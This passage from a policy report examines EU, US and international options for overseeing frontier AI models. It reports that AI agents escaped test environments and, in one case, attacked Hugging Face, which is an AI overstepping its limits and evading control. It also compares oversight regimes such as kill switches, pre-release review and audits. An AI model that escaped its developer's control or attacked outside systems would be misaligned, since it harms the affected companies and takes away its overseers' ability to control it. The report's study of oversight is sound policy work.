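OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission some documents on the summer's escapes from test environments, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relays, unverified, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Office also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the law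 requires, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. Several earlier headlines had described the Commission's requests for information as an investigation. As of 4 December, the Commission had not fined anyone over the escapes.

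If the Commission does open proceedings, the companies have a serious defence, because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes the middle position that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. That aim is sensible, but the text may not support it, because an agent that breaks into a company has not obviously been placed on any market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) rightly presents the cases as a test of the law as much as of the companies.

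### Pressure on a shared enforcer

The EU's 27 member states have given the European Commission the power to enforce these rules. They sit on an AI Board that advises the Commission, but none of them can veto a fine. The Commission has one member from each country and can decide by simple majority, so no single commissioner can block a decision.

Unlike a specialised safety agency, the Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, so an American tariff threat reaches the same institution that would fine OpenAI. EU governments with exports at risk then also have a reason to press the Commission, and they can do so without a formal vote on the case.

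The American government has tried to influence the rules directly. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission criticising the draft code of practice, but the Commission published the final code in July. In August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, but the Commission says Europe decides its own laws. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents in September 2026, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also mentioned the power to recall models. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to worsen relations with Trump, but does not cite American pressure as a reason for the possible delay to January.

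European governments have pushed for leniency as well, partly to protect European companies. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models behind products like ChatGPT, but the final Act kept binding duties. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying it, and about a week later the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Regnier replied that there would be no pause.

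An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed some of the EU AI Act's rules. Those for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved to August 2028. Lobbying probably contributed to the delay, though the technical standards that companies needed were also late. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the original date. The delay therefore affected rules that apply to thousands of European firms, but not those that fall mainly on a few American developers. This is some evidence that the Commission can resist pressure from the US government. It is weaker evidence about how the Commission will enforce safety rules, because it has yet to make a decision that would cost a leading developer much money.

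Virkkunen said that fierce competition could lead companies to sell products they had not tested enough, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). She has nevertheless said that the Act is sufficient for dealing with rogue AI, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. The Act may be enough if the Commission uses the interim orders, but its normal procedure still lets a company decide whether to release a model it calls very dangerous.

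### Models built abroad

China's rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so a foreign company that opened a chatbot to Chinese users would have to file like a domestic one. If it did not, the Cyberspace Administration could have the service blocked. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the leading American models have never gone through the filing process. The process also does not cover models that Chinese developers offer only to users abroad.

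The European rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU. Arab48 reports that the August requests also went to Chinese firms. The Commission can order an American company to give the Commission's testers access to weights on a server in Texas. If the US government forbade the company to comply, the Commission could not run the test, though it could still fine the company or close the European market to it.

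A developer can also keep its most powerful model out of Europe, in which case the threat of a recall has little effect. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say in September which of the versions involved in the agent incidents were available in the EU. The Commission's reading of the Act matters most for models that are kept out of Europe. If an escape that affects the European market is enough to bring a model under the Act, a developer with no European customers for that model could still be answerable to the Commission for what the model did during a test in California.

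## American proposals for mandatory review, penalties and incentives

Congress could replace private letters and voluntary reviews with a published law, as the European Union has done. Members have introduced several bills that would regulate frontier models in very different ways, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. None had become law by late November 2026.

### Five designs for a federal law

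Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their plan for an Energy Department evaluation programme that developers above a set level of computing power would have to join. Most of the 2026 bills would assign testing to a body other than the Energy Department.

The American AI Security Act is fairly close to a conventional licensing scheme. It would give the NSA up to 60 days to review a model. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department and the NSA. Reviewers would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would need another review after substantially modifying the model.

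The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private auditors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would each have to hire one. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards make the expected benefits of its models outweigh their "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The bill gives no formula for weighing benefits against risks, so two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model.

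Anthropic's draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that in June Anthropic had proposed testing like that for aircraft, with a government able to block or reverse deployments that fail. Two days after that proposal, a letter took Fable 5 offline, which may explain why the later draft is much stricter about who can act.

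The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but it includes no review before release. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

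Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this threshold would exempt a new model like Heron on its first day on sale.

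The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the strictest of the five. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a new cabinet department would have to authorise the development of advanced models and approve them again before deployment. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some current models can arguably do both, so the ban could affect products similar to those already on sale.

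In the table, "not reported" marks clauses that the available press and law-firm accounts do not describe.

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NSA | IVO hired by the developer | Developer, and evaluators registered with Commerce | Nobody before release | New Department of AI |
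| Who decides | NSA, through its recommendations | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Homeland Security Secretary | New Department of AI |
| Deadline | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | IVO refers imminent dangers within 72 hours | Evaluators report imminent dangers within 72 hours | Developer reports incidents within 15 days | Not reported |
| If somebody misses it | Developer may release the model | IVO can lose its licence, but the model stays on sale | Model stays on sale unless a judge halts it | Fines of up to $2 million a day | Presumably no release without approval |
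| Penalty or reward | Not reported | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day, or prison, for breaking an order; immunity for IVOs | Not reported | Up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison; forfeiture of assets |
| Appeal | Not reported | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court after a final order | A judge hears the case before any block | Not reported | Not reported |
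| Status, November 2026 | House committees | House committees | Private draft | House committee | In committee |

Only the American AI Security Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act require the government to judge a model before release. Under the first, a dangerous model would be released if the NSA took too long to review it, while the second would hold back even a safe model until the Department of AI reached a decision.

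The daily fines alone may not deter a rich developer. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay $10 million or even $20 million a day and still profit from a popular model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could also order compliance, and people who wilfully break an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

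Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has suggested an incentive instead. Only companies that pass a review would be eligible for federal contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The group also wants a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department, perhaps because a company that sells mainly to consumers could afford to give up the contracts.

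### Heron under two of the bills

Suppose Heron's maker submits the model under the American AI Security Act on 1 March. The NSA's testers get the same results as before, 14% without safeguards and 2% with them. Unless Commerce's rules set a pass mark, the NSA could reasonably recommend no changes, an extra filter, or release only to vetted customers. With the extension, it has until 30 April to decide.

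An official who wanted Heron on sale could ask for more tests and let the 60-day deadline pass rather than approve it, so nobody would have signed a decision that Congress could question later. The company could also use the deadline by sending its training records late. Commerce could prevent this by starting the 60 days only when the file is complete, but an official who wanted to block Heron could then keep asking for more documents.

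Courts would probably have little influence. The company could argue under ordinary administrative law that a recommendation was unreasonable, but judges often defer to intelligence agencies over classified evidence, and Heron might be obsolete before they ruled. Critics who thought Heron was dangerous would have even less chance of succeeding in court, because a missed deadline would leave no finding to challenge.

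Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could put Heron on sale on 1 March without approval if it had published a report on the model's abilities and risks by then. The IVO it hired would already have seen the 14% score. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says that an IVO must refer a model to the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it thinks the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But the public version of Heron scored only 2%, and an IVO that wanted to keep its client could plausibly decide the danger was not imminent.

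Suppose the IVO does refer Heron, and the secretary issues a provisional order on 5 March. He would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he could skip this by explaining in writing why the danger required immediate action. The order would last up to 45 days, until 19 April. The company could request a hearing, at which the department would have to share its evidence and justify the order, though the secretary could choose the hearing officer. He could then issue a final order for another 90 days, until 18 July, and renew it with a new finding.

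Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a secretary could impose another recall of that length without ordinary judicial review. But the secretary would have to tell the company what the danger was and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. Judges could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but not merely because they thought the 2% mattered more than the 14%.

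The bill protects companies from a hostile secretary, but it gives the public less protection if the secretary is lenient. A secretary who wanted Heron to stay on sale could ignore the referral, because the bill allows him to issue an order but does not require him to, and courts rarely force an agency to use an optional power. He would have to consult the new Under Secretary but would not need her agreement.

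The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop any other action taken substantially for that reason. Officials could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from China, and the developer would then have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

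Anthropic's draft would go further by requiring the secretary to get a judge's agreement before Heron came off the market. A judge can act within a day in an emergency, but would have to choose quickly between experts who disagreed about a technical result. Under the draft, a dangerous model would still stay on sale if the secretary decided not to go to court.

### Private verifiers and safe harbours

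The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs some reason to be strict. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. The bill also requires IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the GAO would report on this every year. But *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the centre-left think tank Third Way, warns that auditors paid by developers could become rubber stamps. The government could also influence a verdict by threatening to revoke an IVO's licence, although it would need grounds that the bill recognises.

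The bill's safe harbour protects the verifier, a licensed IVO. If Heron caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A hospital that lost money and records could not sue the IVO. Without some protection, few firms might agree to audit a product that could do billions of dollars of damage. But the fear of lawsuits would also have helped counter an IVO's wish to please its client.

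California has also chosen private verification, through SB 813's verification organisations and AB 1405's registry of auditors. An early version of SB 813, in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The inclusion of verifiers in the new law does not by itself give developers this defence, since a certificate protects a company in court only if a statute says so. Registering auditors under AB 1405 does not determine whether victims can sue a developer.

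As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own substantive duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. California could not then require the testing that Governor Newsom has recommended. A voluntary framework might still be allowed, as might a registry that puts duties only on auditors.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to launch their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to a report in The Information (cited in Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers.

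Most brokers have to join FINRA by law, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. No law would require developers to join the new authority, so they could leave if they disliked a verdict. The authority would also have no government oversight, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its rules. They first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

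In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy find problems even with a supervised version. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry governors, but public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. They also doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would trust an arbiter funded by American companies.

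Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Latta of Ohio, would exempt companies from that law when they coordinate solely to reduce AI security risks, including through delays. This would make a joint pause legally safer, but it could also give established developers a pretext for slowing down a newcomer.

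### Whether Congress can protect the person in charge

The president can dismiss every official who would make the main decisions under the four introduced bills. Trump dismissed an NSA director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025. Congress has traditionally protected some regulators by letting the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

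In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court rejected the same protection for an agency with a single powerful director, and extended that ruling to another agency a year later. Congress therefore cannot protect the sole head of an AI regulator in this way. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns whether Congress can protect even commission members. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in March 2025 without accusing her of misconduct, and in September the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case.

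The case also raised the question of whether judges can reinstate a wrongly dismissed official. If they could award only back pay, an AI commissioner might end up like José Bustani, who won his case after his successor had taken over. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve's unusual structure and history set it apart, but a new AI agency would struggle to claim the same. Anyone drafting a bill would be safest assuming that a president can dismiss whoever runs the certifier, whether that is a single director or a five-member commission.

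The president cannot dismiss private verifiers, but the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can hold. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA, a private regulator, from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI certifier with the power to ban models would probably need similar supervision, by officials whom a president might be able to dismiss.

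The best argument for the court in Anthropic's draft is that federal judges keep their posts for life. Written reasons and prompt reports to Congress also help, because they work no matter who is secretary. None of this compels a secretary to act against a dangerous model, so the public might also need a right to ask a court to review a secretary's refusal to act.

### The case for mandatory review

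Sexton argues that a developer can withdraw from a voluntary test at any time, which the United States would not tolerate for other products that could endanger the public, such as medicines, nuclear energy and cars. The comparison with cars is weak, because American carmakers themselves certify that new cars meet federal safety standards. But he points out that the White House already decides which AI models reach the market, through executive orders and export controls. A statute would then give the government little power that it does not already use, and would require it to explain its decisions. The Institute for Law & AI also wants Congress to legislate soon, because officials have relied on legally doubtful powers and given the affected company no due process.

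Gottheimer's argument is mainly about national security. He welcomed the president's voluntary review but said it "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He thinks private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He also denies wanting to stop AI. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as wanting to "win the race the right way".

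Critics worry most about delay, and Sexton concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years. A fixed deadline helps, but the FDA's experience suggests that hurried reviewers make more mistakes. Sexton would let people who defend critical infrastructure use a model before the public does, and make every decision temporary and, where possible, reversible. Reviewers could also shorten the wait by starting while the developer was still training the model, although they would have to repeat some tests on the finished version.

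Insufficient agency capacity may be a more serious problem than delay. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June, would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and developers could release them if the evaluation was late. Khan, who analysed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the strength of such a requirement depends on the agency's staffing. The same is true of the American AI Security Act.

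If five developers each submitted one new or substantially modified model a month, there would be 60 reviews a year. If each review took 60 days, about ten would be under way at any time, and an agency with 40 testers could assign four to each review. The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but its experts have other work.

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press puts it at $10 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised that amount for three years and given the office a basis in law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the funding or the legal basis. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could test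 the models itself faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

Khan notes that testers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development, a problem money alone would not solve. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop the methods together with the companies it measures. This could lead to regulatory capture, though the companies also have much of the expertise. To guard against this, Khan proposes letting the public comment on every proposed change to the binding rules and making the agency justify each one.

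Large developers could also use the rules to keep out smaller competitors, as Stigler would expect. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by requiring only the biggest companies to hire an IVO, but a small company could then build a dangerous model without outside verification. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for size and computing power but not lower them, even if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

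A federal law could even reduce oversight for a time. Khan warns that Congress might override state laws before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would ban state rules as soon as it became law but give developers up to a year to publish their safety plans. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that the ban could remain even if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules. Congress could fix both problems by overriding state laws only while the federal duties are in force.

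### Prospects after the midterm elections

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Lieu wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but to enact a bill they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

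The elections have made AI harder for Congress to ignore. Crowell & Moring reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, and Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, is joining the House. Senator Mark Warner, who may become chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models.

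State law may be the hardest issue to settle. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the act within hours of its release in June. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not released the text a week later. Lieu is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would do the same. Allowing stricter state rules should attract Democrats, but it removes much of what industry and many Republicans wanted from a federal law, and Obernolte may not support it.

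Emergency powers and incident reporting probably have the best chance of becoming law. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both include them and have sponsors from both parties. The administration is also already considering mandatory reports. Approval before release looks less likely while Trump is president, since his order expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement. A serious attack with a newly released model could change that quickly, but a law written in a hurry might give the president more discretion than any of these bills would.

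## Proposals for a multilateral evaluation body

The bills before Congress would all leave decisions about frontier models with American officials, judges or private verifiers. People elsewhere would still bear much of the risk, since anyone with an account could use a model released in Texas to attack a hospital in Toronto. Researchers have proposed three main ways to give other countries a say in these decisions. An international agency could test models itself, national testers could accept one another's results, or an international body could audit each country's regulator while national testers evaluate the models. None of these arrangements existed for frontier AI in early December 2026, although leaders of 21 countries had asked UN members in September to consider a new body.

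To compare the designs, suppose twenty countries adopt each one in turn and ban companies from selling uncertified models to their citizens. The United States does not take part, but Heron's maker wants to sell in all twenty.

### An agency that tests models itself

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would do for frontier AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. It would write safety standards, check that companies and data centres follow them, and help countries without AI companies share the benefits. The IAEA similarly promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. The promise of benefits gives poorer countries a reason to join, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. That promise could also make an AI agency reluctant to fail a model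 that its members were waiting for.

He expects the agency to grow in stages. National institutes would test models, then share data and methods, and governments would agree on common safeguards at summits. The agency itself would first monitor something easy, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and would inspect data centres last. This could take a long time. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 but did not settle its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. For AI, governments have only just reached the second stage, through the international network's joint exercises.

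A mature agency would ask Heron's maker for the version without safeguards. Its testers could use the company's servers remotely or work at a secure site in California. If the US government did not object, the testers would presumably find the same 14%. A panel of scientists would then judge that result, and the twenty governments would apply the panel's verdict.

If Washington did object, the company would have to choose between risking American retaliation and losing sales in the twenty countries. If retaliation would cost it $6 billion and a year's sales in those countries are worth $1 billion, the company does better to submit Heron only if it puts the chance of retaliation below 17%. If those sales are worth $5 billion, the threshold rises to 83%. The agency's access to models would therefore depend heavily on whether large markets joined. But if the United States made it a crime to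 show Heron to foreign testers, hardly any market would be large enough to persuade the company to submit it.

Keeping Heron off sale would also hurt the members. Criminals elsewhere could still use Heron to attack members' hospitals, while the hospitals could not use it to find their own weaknesses. Members could let vetted defenders use uncertified models, but each exception would reduce what the company lost by refusing the test.

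### A network whose members accept one another's results

Mutual recognition would need far fewer new institutions, because each country would keep its own testers. Belfield points out that if the institutes in the international network agreed on the steps of a good evaluation and each government then wrote those steps into its own rules, the countries would have a common standard.

Heron's maker might have the model tested in Britain, which has the most experienced testers outside the United States. If Heron passed, Canada would accept the certificate, and the model could go on sale in Toronto without another test. As under the Common Criteria, however, the company might pick the most lenient tester. The network could prevent this by choosing the tester by lot and allowing only one attempt.

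Members might also repeat a test for political reasons. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains how the International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs certification schemes for electrical goods, deals with this. Its testing bodies review one another, and countries are forbidden to duplicate tests. A similar rule for AI would stop a government with its own AI company from delaying Heron with repeated tests. But the same rule in aviation would have stopped Europe's regulator from doing its own test flights of the 737 MAX. A sensible compromise would let a member repeat a test if it first published its reasons.

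The network's members might be tempted to accept CAISI's results even if the United States did not join, because CAISI already has access to American models. They would then rely on an office that they had no right to inspect and that had reportedly been told not to publish its findings. An American promise to let members review CAISI's methods would be more valuable to them than the certificate.

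### Audits of countries in civil aviation

Trager's group prefers to certify countries, an approach that draws largely on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that audits how its 193 members oversee their own airlines, airports and aircraft. The audits cover eight areas, including a country's aviation law, its staff licensing and whether it fixes the safety problems it finds. ICAO publishes each country's level of compliance and can flag a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground an aircraft.

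National regulators can penalize countries that fall short of ICAO's standards. The FAA assesses other countries against these standards and can restrict all the airlines of a country that fails. In May 2021, for example, it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. China and the European Union have related rules. Countries can also act immediately in an emergency, as Britain did in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai desert.

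A country that fails an audit can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there until the country had resolved its safety concern. Few governments have people who can evaluate a frontier model, so this kind of help might be as useful as the audits.

The paper notes that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training must explain much of that, and ICAO began regular compulsory audits only in 1999. The paper also cites the Financial Action Task Force, which audits countries' rules on money laundering and publicly lists the countries whose rules are weak. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is better evidence that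 audits and lists can change what governments do, though the figures measure compliance rather than money laundering itself, which is harder to measure.

### Certifying countries that regulate AI

Under jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organisation would set minimum standards and audit each country's AI regulator. Trager and colleagues sketch a system in which national regulators license the development and release of models above a certain level of computing power, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Auditors would check whether a country had adopted the rules and could enforce them.

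Members would then refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, including goods made with the help of uncertified AI. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and models to those countries. In the strictest version, a country would have to apply these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments usually have to agree before punishing an offender, and each would rather leave the cost to others. This version would make punishment the default, so they would need an agreement to avoid it. The proposal acknowledges that this version would be harder to launch, and that one large market leaving might lead others to leave.

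If the United States refused the audit, Heron and every other American model would be barred, however safe, and so would an Irish accounting program that relied on Heron. The twenty governments would be barring a good part of their own software industries, and would probably look for a reason to certify the United States. A verdict on the whole American AI industry would also attract more political pressure than a verdict on any single model. If the IMF went easier on countries whose votes mattered to the United States, an AI auditor would have at least as much reason to go easy on the United States.

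If the United States joined and passed the audit, American officials would test Heron, and foreign officials would never need to see the 14% figure. This would protect secrets well, but an American mistake would spread to twenty countries, much as the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX spread abroad. Auditors who checked the FAA's laws, staffing and procedures might easily have missed the late change to the plane's MCAS flight-control software.

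The design's main advantage is that auditors could look for political interference directly. They could ask who can dismiss the head of the testing office, whether officials set the pass mark before the test, how many models went on sale because a reviewer missed a deadline, and whether another ministry can overrule the result. The United States would have had trouble answering several of these questions in 2026. However, auditors who visited every few years could miss a short episode, such as when the US government chose a head for CAISI and replaced them within days. Annual reports and a confidential channel for testers who came under pressure would help.

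### Access to chips as the incentive

Belfield proposes an international agency as one of four institutions that he thinks could support each other. National regulators would supervise training runs above a threshold of computing power, and the agency would harmonise and monitor their rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would use computer chips to persuade countries to join and to reward those that complied. The United States and its allies could also build frontier models in a joint project with private companies.

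The chips agreement borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries may not export nuclear material to states outside the IAEA's safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Only about one chip in 400,000 is this advanced, so the restriction would affect few products. It would also need active help from only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country could not rely on its existing stock for long, because new generations of chips soon make older ones uncompetitive.

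Enforcement would start with a registry of who owns each chip. Later chips might show their location by how quickly they responded to a coded signal, or stop working unless they regularly received a new authorisation. Requiring authorisation would be very effective, but whoever held the keys could switch off another country's data centres over an unrelated dispute. Belfield lists control by several parties as a possible feature, and the agreement would probably need it.

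He expects smuggling and resentment from countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no suitable regulator when he wrote. China might also see the agreement as hostile. He replies that American controls already deny China the best chips, whereas the agreement would give it a way to regain access. The plan assumes that better models will keep needing far more computing power. He concedes that the plan becomes much less attractive if developers find more efficient methods or learn to spread training over many sites.

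The bigger problem is that other countries could not easily use chips as an incentive to bring the United States into an agreement, though chips could help a willing United States bring in others. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the other four suppliers depend heavily on American protection. The Netherlands comes closest to having its own leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government is unlikely to withhold those machines from American chip plants because of Heron.

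Belfield thinks the joint project could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one company or one state. But its member governments would own the model they had to test, and would have spent billions on it before their testers reported their findings.

### Secrets, money and votes

A body that tests models itself needs to know much more than one that audits regulators. Less advanced countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and AI companies would fear losing their own secrets in the same way. Trager and colleagues therefore want national regulators to act as a barrier between the companies and the international staff. They also suggest copying how the IAEA handles intelligence from its members. After the Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to accept such intelligence, but only let a few staff who had signed confidentiality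 agreements see it.

A country might recommend a test without explaining why it is necessary, if the explanation would reveal how to build a better model. The paper acknowledges that an unexplained standard would persuade fewer people. Withholding the explanation could also let a powerful country introduce a test that favors its own companies.

Monitoring can be less intrusive for some purposes. Belfield describes coded checks that show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. These could help uncover a secret training run, but they would not show how good Heron is at hacking, so testers would still need the model.

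Funding is probably the easiest problem to solve. UK AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, so twenty members splitting the cost of a similar body equally would each pay $4 million. A single member could then leave without doing much damage. The chemical weapons inspectors, who relied on one large contributor, were easier to intimidate.

Voting power is harder to allocate, because a fair system might not attract the countries that develop frontier models. The IAEA's outgoing board gives seats on the next board to the ten countries it judges most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would guarantee seats for the United States and China and leave room for others as they caught up. Another option is to weight votes by economic output. If every country joined, the United States would have about 26% of the votes and China about 17%. A two-thirds majority requirement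 would let the two countries block a decision together but not alone, while a three-quarters requirement would let the United States block any decision alone.

Giving powerful countries this influence is easier to defend in votes on budgets or standards, but it would be a bad way to decide whether Heron had passed. Governments could keep weighted voting for general rules and leave verdicts on individual models to scientists who serve fixed terms and do not come from the developer's country.

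A network could start soonest because its institutes already exist. A testing agency would need a treaty or matching national laws, and probably years of recruitment. Jurisdictional certification would also take years to negotiate, but once national regulators were working, it would add no delay to each model's release. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed that a summit begin the process and that governments agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Governments have since held several AI summits but have not agreed on a structure.

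### The September statement and the Paris call

The first meeting of all UN members dedicated to AI governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a more specific appeal, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, as did the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

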